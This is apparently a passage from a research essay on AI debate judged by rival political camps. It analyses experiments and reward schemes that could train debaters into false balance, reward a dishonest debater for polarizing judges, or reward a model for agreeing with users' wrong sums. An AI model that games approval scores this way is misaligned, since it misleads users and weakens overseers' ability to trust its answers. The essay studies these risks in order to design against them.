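If a debate moved people at that lower rate on the earlier invented claim, which 90% of camp A and 20% of camp B accept, acceptance would rise to 44% in camp B and fall to 82% in camp A. It would fall in camp A because 13.1% of the confident judges who started out right in the experiment ended up wrong. Most of camp B would still reject the claim, and its bridging score would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, below the required 0.40.

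Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 sessions of consultancy, in which the AI defended the wrong answer half the time. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while skeptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for skeptics, and only the first was statistically significant. Consultancy is also a weak baseline. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), other researchers have criticized it as a benchmark, and judges agree more with stronger consultants, which makes the judges less accurate.

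Judges changed their minds more often in the consultancy sessions, where a lone AI argued without an opponent, than in debates. When the lone AI argued for the truth, skeptics who had started out wrong switched in 72% of 43 sessions, compared with 46% in debates. A debater defending the false answer seems to help some people keep their mistakes. But when the lone AI argued for the falsehood, about 60% of the mainstream judges and 39% of the skeptics who had started out right switched to the wrong answer, compared with 13% and 17% in debates. An adviser who always told the truth would correct more people than a debate does, but debate is used because nobody can guarantee that an adviser will be truthful.

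The researchers chose the debate judges from the 68 people who had judged the consultancy sessions, inviting back 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These skeptics were probably easier to persuade with evidence than most, and they had already practiced on similar claims.

The skeptics were hardly a mistaken camp. They began only two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, because many of the claims had little to do with what divided the two groups. For example, one claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and another was that talking can release droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. The claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients comes closer to a case where the evidence favors one camp, but the accuracy figures combine all the claims.

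### Two judges who have to agree

Rahman and colleagues scored each judge alone, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what a cross-partisan rule would do. Suppose a mainstream judge and a skeptical judge read the same debate and decide separately, and the rule gives a verdict only if they agree. After a debate, the mainstream judge is right 71.1% of the time and the skeptical judge 69.0%. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time (0.711 × 0.690), both are wrong 9% of the time (0.289 × 0.310), and they disagree the other 42% of the time.

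The rule then gives a verdict on 58% of questions, and about 85% of those verdicts are correct. That is much better than either judge alone, but two questions in five get no verdict. The table compares this with the same judges before the debate and with two invented pairs:

| Accuracy of the two judges | Both right | Both wrong | Split | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64.2% and 62.0% (before debate) | 40% | 14% | 47% | 75% |
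| 71.1% and 69.0% (after debate) | 49% | 9% | 42% | 85% |
| 90% and 50% (invented) | 45% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% and 20% (invented) | 18% | 8% | 74% | 69% |

Real judges are unlikely to err independently. Both read the same transcript, so a weak performance by the honest debater or a convincing piece of misinformation could mislead them both. If one debate in ten misled everyone who read it and each judge's overall accuracy stayed the same, the share of debates on which they split would fall to 31%, but only 79% of their agreed verdicts would be right.

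Political loyalty has the opposite effect. When the evidence is one-sided, one judge wants the true answer and the other the false one, so the same debate tends to leave them on opposite sides. The pair with accuracies of 90% and 50% has about the same average accuracy as the real judges but disagrees on half the questions. The pair with accuracies of 90% and 20% disagrees on about three in four.

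The 42% is an average over many claims, most of which neither group had much reason to resist. In a mixed set of questions, split verdicts would probably be concentrated on the ones that divide the camps, so a training process's method for handling split verdicts would apply mostly to those questions.

### Judges who know little about the topic

In their 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues started with judges who differed more in accuracy. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which involves making mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about one of these topics. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. The five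 experiments had 507 participants in total, each of whom took part in only one session.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, although those judges became much more confident.

Accuracy rose the most among people who began with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 36 who had first picked the false statement, 13 switched to the true one, and two of the nine who had first picked the true statement switched to the false one. The group had only 45 people, and the gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

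The two belief groups can serve as the camps in the formulas described earlier. Before the debate, 61.7% of the people with the right general belief and 20.0% of the others picked the true statement. If each statement were scored by its lower share across the two camps, the false statement would have won, 0.38 to 0.20. After the debate the shares were 70.2% and 44.4%, and the true statement would have won, 0.44 to 0.30. But it would still have lacked a majority in the mistaken group, and its bridging score would have been 0.27, well under 0.40. On these averages, debate would overcome the veto if the rule had to pick a winner, but not under the stricter versions.

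Pooling judges gave the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, grouped them in threes afterwards, and gave more weight to the votes of more confident people. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. But groups in which most members began with the wrong general belief rose only from 19.4% to 44.4%, the same final accuracy as mistaken people judging alone. Groups with a better-informed majority rose from 72.2% to 86.1%.

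When people who had read a debate discussed it in small groups, their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose by about five points.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Simulating judges might be easier than recruiting equal numbers from each camp. Carro and colleagues tried this by instructing AI models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, with mixed results. Among the mistaken models, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of this variation may reflect how each model reconciled the two requests.

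Rahman and colleagues got better results by having GPT-4o play the human judges, based on each person's demographic details, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. When the debaters knew whom they were addressing, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But that gap is a poor sign if the aim is to find out what those people would accept. After debates, a simulated skeptic agreed with the real one 64.8% of the time, while the same model without the role agreed with that person 70.4% of the time.

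Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it, which allowed a closer look at who gives way. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority judges who adopted it |
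|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though they had reported more confidence. In the mixed panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often, though the difference was significant only with seven judges, not with three. This gives some support to the idea that variety among judges helps correct views survive. The mixed panels varied both the underlying models and the profiles, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The profiles included "lifelong Democrat" and "lifelong Republican", but only as one attribute among several.

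Requiring consensus reduced accuracy the most. When two of three uniform judges had been assigned the right belief, the panel's majority was right 92.6% of the time after reading the debate, but the panel was right only 81.9% of the time when it had to reach consensus. A single mistaken judge can apparently cause errors under a consensus rule that it could not cause in a majority vote.

### Judges who belong to a party

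Neither experiment selected judges by political identity. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because they wanted judges with weak opinions, and they argue that politically polarized topics often have no objective answer. Many don't, but the questions of Obama's birthplace and the Los Angeles vote count do. In their 2025 experiment, the AI that decided the debates was told to stay objective, so none of the opinionated judges described to the debaters gave a verdict.

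Rahman and colleagues recorded whether their judges were conservative, liberal or moderate. They included political leaning in their statistical model of consultancy, but in the model of debate they replaced it with whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area. They also staged debates about climate claims, which would have matched American party divisions better, but only AI models judged them. No published experiment seems to have asked Democrats and Republicans to judge AI debates on settled facts that one party disputes and reported the results by party.

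Research outside AI debate suggests that partisans do change their minds. In a 2019 study by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, Democrats and Republicans estimated numbers on politically charged topics and revised their answers after seeing other people's. Their estimates became more accurate and the gap between the parties narrowed, though no one in the study was arguing for the wrong number.

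The strongest evidence that argument can move committed believers concerns conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model that argued against it, and rated their belief again. The same researchers had found in 2024 that such conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, unusually large effects for a correction. The new paper reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed one feature at a time to find out what causes the effect.

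The effect survived when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This fits the view that people reject corrections partly because they have never seen a good answer to their own reasons. The second experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

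A debate before partisan judges would probably change fewer minds, for three reasons. Participants chose their own conspiracy theories, which may not divide the parties. The AI also had no opponent, like the truthful lone adviser in the COVID-19 experiment, which corrected far more skeptics than debates did. Finally, a judge has to pick an answer, and even after a large drop in belief, such as from 85 to 60, would still vote for the theory.

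Two studies had partisans talk with an AI that took a political side, though neither tested a disputed fact about the world. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes talking with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, asking what that party thinks about environmental policy. Their estimates of the other party's views improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with gains among members of both parties. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) paired Democrats and Republicans with a chatbot that took an assigned party and position, then asked them to rate their own statement on the issue again. A changed rating in that study reflects a changed opinion, which may be no more accurate than the old one.

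Courts offer a longer record of partisan people judging two-sided arguments. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that judges' ideology strongly influences their rulings. Some of that influence reflects values, since two judges who read the evidence identically can still rule differently if one worries more about releasing dangerous people and the other about jailing harmless ones. But the review also cites experiments and observational studies in which ideology distorted how judges evaluated the evidence itself. Professional training and opposing lawyers don't remove this distortion, and judges of AI debates would usually have less training.

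A judge's view of the speaker also matters. As its title indicates, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that AI models are less persuasive to people who think the models are politically biased. This is a problem for debate on one-sided evidence, because the honest debater always argues for the answer that one camp wants. Judges from the other camp may take that as a sign of bias and discount the argument, however good its evidence is.

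## Whether the rule teaches AI debaters false balance

*False balance* means presenting two answers as equally supported when the evidence clearly favors one. The idea comes from criticism of news reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers printed between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that human activity was contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closer to what climate scientists were reporting. Without having to write anything false, reporters suggested a much wider scientific split than existed by quoting someone from each side, as their profession had taught them to.

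An AI debater could pick up the same habit from its training target. In the experiments with opposed judges, many people kept a mistaken answer even after hearing a good case against it. A debater that needs those people's approval risks losing it by asking them to change their minds, and may do better by describing both views and leaving the question open.

### Why training can't stay silent

A filter such as Community Notes can leave a deadlocked note unpublished. In training, each attempt can make the AI more likely to repeat it, less likely to repeat it, or neither, and designers have to decide which effect a deadlock should have.

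Suppose someone asks an AI where Obama was born, and the AI drafts three answers. The table gives each answer's approval in the camp that likes it less, and its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Lower camp score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt: he was born in Honolulu, and the forgery claim is false | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Hedged: the records show that he was born in Honolulu, though some people still question them | 0.50 | 0.9 |
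| Both-sides: some cite the state's records, and others say that officials forged them | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, although balanced responses scored about 0.68 with each side in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, where the questions were about values.

A filter would withhold the blunt answer without changing the AI that wrote it. Training on the lower camp score would make the AI less likely to write such an answer again. Some training methods, including the one behind *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, sample several answers to the same question and compare each score with the group's average, which here is 0.46. Training would discourage the blunt answer, which scores 0.26 below the average, and most strongly encourage the both-sides answer, which scores 0.22 above it. Scoring the blunt answer as zero, to record that the camps reached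 no verdict, would discourage it more, because it would then be 0.39 below the new average.

### Split verdicts in a debate

Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained their debaters against a single AI judge, so they never had to decide what to do when judges disagreed, as designers who use a cross-partisan rule would. Suppose one judge from each camp hears every debate about the birthplace, and they pick the true answer 90% and 20% of the time, as before. If they decide independently, they agree on the true answer in 18% of debates and split in 74%.

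If the designers gave each debater half a point for a split, the honest debater would earn 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55 points per debate and the dishonest one 0.45. These are the average vote shares across the two camps, so training would still lean slightly toward the truth. But debate is meant to find out which answers are right, and designers may later train a question-answering AI on the verdicts. Three out of four of those verdicts would be ties, even though public records settle the fact being debated.

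Half credit also gives a losing debater a reason to make the question partisan. Suppose 85% of each camp would accept the true answer to a nonpolitical question. The dishonest debater then earns 0.15 points per debate. If it persuades camp B that the true answer is what the other party wants them to believe, and camp B's share falls to 40%, it earns 0.375, even though it has won over only one camp.

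Discarding split verdicts avoids recording a false tie, but it removes most of the questions with one-sided evidence. Suppose a training set has 900 ordinary questions, on which each judge is right 80% of the time, and 100 questions with one-sided evidence, like the birthplace one. The judges agree on 68% of the ordinary questions and 26% of the others, so 612 and 26 verdicts remain. Questions with one-sided evidence drop from 10% of the training set to 4%. Debaters also still have an incentive to polarize the judges, because a losing debater is better off if the designers discard the debate.

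An AI's answers to the discarded questions would then depend mostly on habits it learned elsewhere, which may already include listing perspectives. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 unfinished sentences before and after alignment training, the stage that shapes a raw language model into an assistant. The raw model completed a sentence about abortion access with an argument that access should be a right. The trained model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against. It even began its advice on the best way to cook a steak by saying that this was a matter of personal preference. Meta had trained this model on preference comparisons without any cross-partisan rule, so the rule would not be the only source of a both-sides habit.

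A third possibility is to score each debater by its own approval in the less friendly camp, regardless of the opponent's score. This creates the incentive shown in the table of three answers. The debater can raise its score by finding better evidence or by claiming less, and claiming less is usually easier.

Softer claims can win even if the judges must choose between two answers, because each debater states its own answer and one of them can argue that the question is unsettled. Suppose that "born in Hawaii," the true answer, gets 90% of camp A and 20% of camp B against "born abroad," and wins with an average of 55%. Against "nobody knows for sure," it might lose some of camp A and half of its supporters in camp B. If its shares fall to 75% and 10%, its average is 42.5% and it loses. "Nobody knows for sure" would probably also beat "born abroad," since nearly all of camp A would prefer it.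 Two debaters free to choose their answers would then both end up saying that nobody knows.

A good argument could prevent this. With camp A at 75%, the honest debater needs just over 25% of camp B instead of 10%, and some people who started out wrong in the COVID-19 debates did switch. But the opponent's case is now easier to make, because it only has to show that some doubt remains rather than that the certificate is a forgery.

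### Sending splits to someone else

Designers could also send split verdicts to someone who knows the subject. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Two experts label each AI response, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the disagreement seems reasonable and deep, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The researchers acknowledge that forcing every case into a single label hides real ambiguity, and they plan to start marking it.

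In debate, this would keep one-sided questions in the training set, labeled with the right answer, but the camps would no longer decide them. If judges split as often as estimated for the COVID-19 debates, outside experts would decide about two questions in five, including most of the politically contested ones. A losing camp would object to these experts for the same reason it objects to fact-checkers.

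Another idea is to keep the flawed verdicts but tell the AI whose verdicts they are. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to every training example, then test whether the AI behaves better after training when they describe a better evaluator to it. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's sum was correct, and the reward often favored agreeing with the user even when the sum was wrong. The model trained without descriptions accepted 47.9% of wrong sums, compared with 21.6% for the model trained with them and given a description of a strict evaluator after training.

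A debater could similarly train with the label "one judge from each camp" and then go into use with the label "a judge who has checked the records." That seems promising because Harris and colleagues trained on a systematic error, and a camp's error is systematic too. However, three of their nine training runs failed to improve, and checking a disputed fact is much harder than checking a one-digit sum. In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles. The labels raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model scored 82.0% without training on those articles.

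### Adding an accuracy score

If designers can score accuracy separately, they can reward both things at once. Give accuracy a weight *w* and the lower camp score a weight of 1 − *w*. The three answers then score:

- blunt: 0.20 + 0.80*w*
- hedged: 0.50 + 0.40*w*
- both-sides: 0.68 − 0.18*w*

Setting the last two equal gives *w* = 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. Setting the first two equal gives *w* = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The both-sides answer wins when accuracy has a weight below 0.31, the hedged answer wins from there to 0.75, and the blunt answer wins above that:

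| Weight on accuracy | Blunt | Hedged | Both-sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.58 | **0.64** |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | **0.84** | 0.82 | 0.54 |

A modest weight on accuracy is therefore enough to remove false balance from this example, and a wide range of weights produces an answer that most people would consider acceptable. The blunt answer wins only if approval has very little weight. That may be reasonable, since the hedged answer is only slightly less accurate and gets much more approval.

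How much accuracy a hedge loses depends on the evidence. Suppose we treat each answer as a stated probability and penalize it by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 means true and 0 means false. If the evidence makes a claim 99% likely, the expected penalty is about 0.01 for saying 99%, 0.02 for saying 90% and 0.25 for saying 50%, so a slight hedge loses little accuracy but a both-sides answer loses a lot. If the evidence makes the claim only 60% likely, the expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.39 for saying 99%. The both-sides answer is then nearly as accurate as the best one, and the blunt answer is much worse. A reward that penalized every hedge would make the AI overconfident about open questions.

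Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, test how AI models describe political parties' positions. They count both "false certainty" and "false uncertainty" (expressing doubt when the evidence is clear) as errors. On questions about the 2025 German election, three current models met the researchers' standards about 97% of the time when the supplied evidence was clear and 80% when it contradicted itself. This is mildly reassuring about current models, since they mostly stated clear positions clearly, but reporting what a party has promised is easier than telling its voters that one of their beliefs is false.

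#### Where an accuracy score would come from

The thresholds above assume that the both-sides answer gets an accuracy score of 0.5. A common accuracy check would give it 1.0, because the check splits a response into separate claims and tests whether each is true. "Some cite the state's records" is true, and so is "others say that officials forged them." The blunt and hedged answers also contain only true claims, so all three get 1.0. The both-sides answer then wins at every accuracy weight below 1 because it has the highest camp score.

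*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), another Forum AI project, checks factual accuracy by having raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and true if the matter is ambiguous. It tests neutrality separately, and its neutrality standards, as Goldfarb and colleagues describe them, count "false equivalence between evidence-strong and evidence-weak claims" as a failure. Designers who want to discourage false balance would need a score like the one for neutrality.

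Experts also agreed more about neutrality than about facts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts reached 0.72 when judging whether a response was neutral and 0.39 when judging whether single claims were true. Wilde and colleagues say that most of the factual disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported the claim that "most states" openly criticize the UN Security Council's structure. Claims about a birth certificate or a county's vote count should cause fewer such problems. Still, a debater could exploit the grader's mistakes if the accuracy score were this noisy, and designers would have to account for that when they choose *w*.

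Experts and AI graders can also be wrong in ways that favor one camp. The weight *w* reflects how much more designers trust the accuracy grader than the two camps, so any dispute about the grader's politics becomes a dispute about *w*.

Designers could instead multiply the scores, which gives the blunt answer 0.20, the hedged answer 0.45 and the both-sides answer 0.34. The hedged answer then wins without anyone choosing a weight. A completely false answer gets zero however popular it is, which a weighted sum doesn't guarantee. But a completely true answer also gets zero if nobody in one camp approves of it, which restores the veto in its strongest form.

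Another option is to check accuracy first and compare approval only among the answers that pass. X does something similar in Collaborative Notes, a feature it introduced in February 2026, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) reports that the system rejects drafts that score low on an AI's estimate of accuracy before raters see them. In the example, a minimum accuracy of 0.8 would remove the both-sides answer, so the hedged one would win, and a minimum of 0.95 would leave only the blunt one. X's check would work this way only if its estimate penalizes notes that contain no false claims but avoid a conclusion.

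### Training on community feedback

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training an AI on the ratings of people who disagree, and the idea has since moved beyond a proposal. They warned of bland text and persuasive errors, and suggested remedies for both. The errors worried them because a capable writer could assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

To make the notes less bland, they rewarded notes for a new style or a different angle on the subject. This might make the notes more varied, but it doesn't reward reaching a conclusion. A note could describe both sides of the birthplace dispute in a fresh way and earn both rewards.

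Their remedy for persuasive errors was debate. One AI would attack a proposed note by checking whether its sources support it and searching for evidence against it, while another AI defended it. The rater would then decide between them. Debate could expose invented sources or misleading quotations, which are hard for a volunteer to find alone. It would do less about false balance, because the attacker would find no false statement in the both-sides answer. The attacker could point out that the answer omits the conclusion the evidence supports, but a rater who rejects that conclusion would have no reason to mark the answer down for that.

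X has since built an AI writer along similar lines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a system that includes a version of the AI model Grok trained further on what raters had previously found helpful. Miller, Baxter and another co-author, Keith Coleman, also co-wrote the 2025 proposal. The 2026 paper doesn't present this training as the reinforcement learning proposed in 2025, but it has the same goal of producing notes that raters will approve. From June 2 to June 29, 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published.

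The system also predicts approval at several other points. One model estimates whether a post will probably get a published note. Another, also trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and the system drops drafts that score too low. After submission, a third model tracks incoming ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In the largest pool of posts, the system wrote drafts for 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and had a note published on 946.

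Some of the missing drafts were probably wrong or badly sourced, since one check compares images in the post with those in the cited sources. But an accurate draft that would divide the camps also does badly on every prediction of approval. On the older system, an accurate note that one camp rejected still reached the raters and appeared in the public data, where DiResta could count it. A writer that predicts the rejection may never submit the note, so a study of proposed notes would miss it.

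X's limits on AI writers create the same incentive. How many notes an AI account may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of published notes minus the number that raters judged unhelpful, divided by the total. Notes with at least ten ratings count toward the total even if raters deadlocked over them, so a deadlock counts against the AI that wrote the note. A writer with 100 counted notes, 20 of them published and none judged unhelpful, has a hit rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day. If it also writes 100 accurate notes on contested posts, and X publishes five while raters deadlock over the rest, its hit rate falls to 12.5%. At 10%, it may submit only 50 notes a day.

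Miller and colleagues measure success by whether notes reach helpful status, which is weak evidence about false balance. Their month of data begins on the day of the Los Angeles primary, so it includes the days when none of the corrections to the ballot rumor appeared.

#### Revising a note until raters like it

Collaborative Notes come closer to showing how raters' feedback changes a text. Keith Coleman told Engadget (*X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026) that the feature would also allow "continuous learning from community feedback." De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts and found that revision raised their helpfulness scores, especially for notes with many versions. Still, partly because few people rated them, only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of other AI notes.

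The researchers also looked at 285 revisions in which the AI had adopted at least one suggestion. Helpfulness scores rose more after raters had challenged a claim in the previous draft, and less if strongly partisan raters had made the suggestions. The score would rise whether a challenge led the AI to correct a mistake or to withdraw an accurate claim that one camp disliked. The AI adopted 1.2% of suggestions that only expressed a value judgment and 37.7% of those that criticized sources, which is some reason to think that it was mostly fixing real problems. Fact-checkers could check this by comparing the first and last versions of each note, without knowing which came first, and recording which one states a clearer conclusion.

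Even without training, choosing among drafts by predicted approval has a similar effect. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* describes Supernotes, a system in which an AI writes several candidate notes based on existing ones and picks the one that a simulated jury of diverse raters would most likely find helpful. If the candidates were the three answers about Obama, the jury would pick the both-sides answer. Selection is limited to the candidates the AI writes, whereas training makes the AI write more answers like the winner.

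### Rewarding political even-handedness

The closest experiment on how balance rewards affect an AI comes from research on political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports that training a model only for balance pushes it toward hedging, refusals and "both-sides framing," which score well on balance without answering the question. By contrast, training only for helpfulness leads the model to adopt whatever slant the user's request invites.

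The researchers therefore had an AI judge rate how close a response was to the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and how much it helped the user, then multiplied the two scores. A perfectly balanced but empty response got a low reward because it scored low on helpfulness. They mixed prompts scored this way with others that rewarded only helpfulness. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, the open model Qwen3-14B rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on a test of balance and from 51.6% to 95.1% on a test of helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3% on the same tests.

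This is good evidence that a second score can stop a model from winning by saying nothing, but not that it stops false balance. A long, detailed response that gives the best case for both the Hawaiian records and forgery would be helpful in this sense, and it would sit at the midpoint between two opposed examples. The researchers mostly paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, for which a midpoint makes more sense. AI models also did all the grading.

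AI companies test their own models for political bias in related ways. Anthropic's test, which Harris and colleagues borrowed, gives a model the same task from opposite political perspectives and scores the two responses on even-handedness, refusals and hedging. Equal treatment is fair when the requests are for essays for and against gun control. But if they are for essays arguing that Obama was and wasn't born in Hawaii, a model that wrote two equally convincing essays would have to mislead in one of them. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, avoids part of this problem because it counts one-sided coverage as bias only where there are several legitimate perspectives, though someone still has to decide which perspectives are legitimate.

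A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids manipulating answers in favor of ideological dogmas. On this wording, false balance about a settled fact would break the truth-seeking principle, because reliable information about it is neither incomplete nor contradictory. But a company worried about losing a contract may find it safer to hedge on such a fact than to defend a plain answer to an official who dislikes it.

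Scores for neutrality and accuracy don't necessarily rise together. Wilde and colleagues tested four models in May 2026:

| Model | Responses that passed on neutrality | Responses with no false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5 was much more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7 and somewhat less neutral. Four models are too few to show a trade-off between accuracy and neutrality, and Grok 4.3 doesn't fit one because it was last on both measures. But the results show that a company could substantially improve its neutrality score without learning whether its model had become more or less accurate.

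### Balance on value questions

Much of the concern about false balance disappears if the question is about values. A debater who presents both sides of the voucher dispute and declines to pick one hasn't misreported any evidence. Goldfarb and colleagues' neutrality standards reflect this by having an evaluator first classify the user's question. If the user asks what people *should* do, the response should present the sides evenly without steering them. If the question is loaded, the response should correct the false premise without overcorrecting. Refusing a user's request to argue for a position counts as a failure.

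Designers could use the same classification in training, with the reward based on the camps' approval for value questions and mainly on an accuracy score for factual ones. Mixed questions would need to be split. In a debate about vouchers, for example, the AI could earn one score for reporting the test-score studies correctly and another for presenting each side's values in a way that both camps accept.

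People would then fight over how each question is classified. Those who doubt the birth certificate could say the dispute is really about how far to trust government officials, which sounds like a value question and would entitle their view to equal space. The designers would need a test that doesn't depend on how many people object. One such test is whether a record could settle the question. By that test, the birthplace question stays factual even if half the country disputes the answer.

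### An experiment that could settle it

None of this evidence shows what happens when debaters train on the approval of rival camps. Researchers could test this by training four copies of one model to debate the same questions, changing only the reward. The first copy would train on the verdict of a single randomly chosen judge, the second on the lower of the two camps' approval rates, and the third on that lower rate combined with an accuracy score. The fourth would train on the correct answer alone, as a benchmark.

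The questions should include settled facts unwelcome to the left and an equal number unwelcome to the right. They should also include factual questions on which the evidence is mixed, since hedging is the right response to those. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell whether a debater had learned false balance or appropriate caution, and a reward that made debaters blunt about everything would look like a success.

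Real Democrats and Republicans would have to supply the approval ratings, but training needs far more ratings than people can give, so the researchers would probably train an AI to predict each camp's ratings. They should then test the finished debaters on new people from both parties, because simulated judges have been poor at matching real skeptics' decisions.

The main result would be how much confidence each debater expresses in the right answer before and after training. Experts who don't know which copy wrote a response could estimate that confidence as a probability. If training on the lower camp score teaches false balance, confidence on settled questions should fall relative to the copy trained on correct answers, and more debaters should start to claim that the matter is open. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of responses that state the right conclusion, the researchers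 would need about 200 settled questions for each copy. They should report results separately for facts unwelcome to the left and facts unwelcome to the right, because a fall on only one side would mean that the rule protects one camp more than the other.

Debaters that need approval from a hostile camp might instead learn to explain the evidence better, as the note about Lauren Boebert's vote did, and reach the right conclusion as often as before with more people accepting it. If so, the worry about false balance would be wrong, at least for those questions and judges.

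Researchers could first run a smaller study without training a debater. They could write blunt, hedged and both-sides answers to a few dozen settled questions and ask members of both parties to rate them. These ratings would replace the invented 0.20, 0.50 and 0.68. If the hedged answers scored as well as the both-sides ones in the camp that dislikes the truth, a debater would gain nothing by using false balance instead of hedging.

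## Moral questions on which one camp may be right

The experiment just described would compare each debater's answers with a known right answer, but on a moral question the researchers would have nothing to compare them with. Yet nearly everyone now thinks one side of the American slavery dispute was right, so a camp can apparently be right without a record to prove it. Whether a cross-partisan endorsement rule would miss the right answer depends partly on what it means for a moral answer to be right.

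### What "best-supported" means without a record

Philosophers have not settled whether moral judgments state facts, express attitudes or do something in between. For this reason, Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, leaves purely moral disputes out of his account of political disagreement.

If moral claims are true or false in the way that claims about a birthplace are, then slavery was wrong even where most voters approved of it, and a rule that required those voters' approval would have rejected the true claim that it was wrong. Approval from both camps might still be evidence of truth, as it is for notes, if people accept true moral claims more readily than false ones. Fact-checkers can test this for notes by grading a sample, but nobody could grade a sample of moral claims without first answering the moral questions.

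Moral claims may instead have better or worse justifications, whether or not anything makes them true. In private notes from around 1854, Abraham Lincoln reasoned that if a man may enslave another because his own skin is lighter, then the next man with still lighter skin may enslave him. The argument needs no factual evidence, because it shows that the slaveholder's reason would also permit his own enslavement, which he would never accept. On this account, the best-supported answer is the one whose reasons survive such tests. The rule would lead to that answer only if judges changed their votes when an argument exposed an inconsistency, and most slaveholders didn't change their minds despite decades of antislavery argument. Designers could make that answer more likely to win by asking judges whether a debater had answered the inconsistency, instead of which conclusion they preferred.

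Or moral claims may express commitments rather than report facts, so that someone who calls slavery wrong is taking a stand against it. There would then be no right answer for the rule to miss, and approval from both camps would show only that their commitments overlap. Even so, not every result would be acceptable, because a person committed to ending slavery would still object to an AI that learned to recommend a compromise over it.

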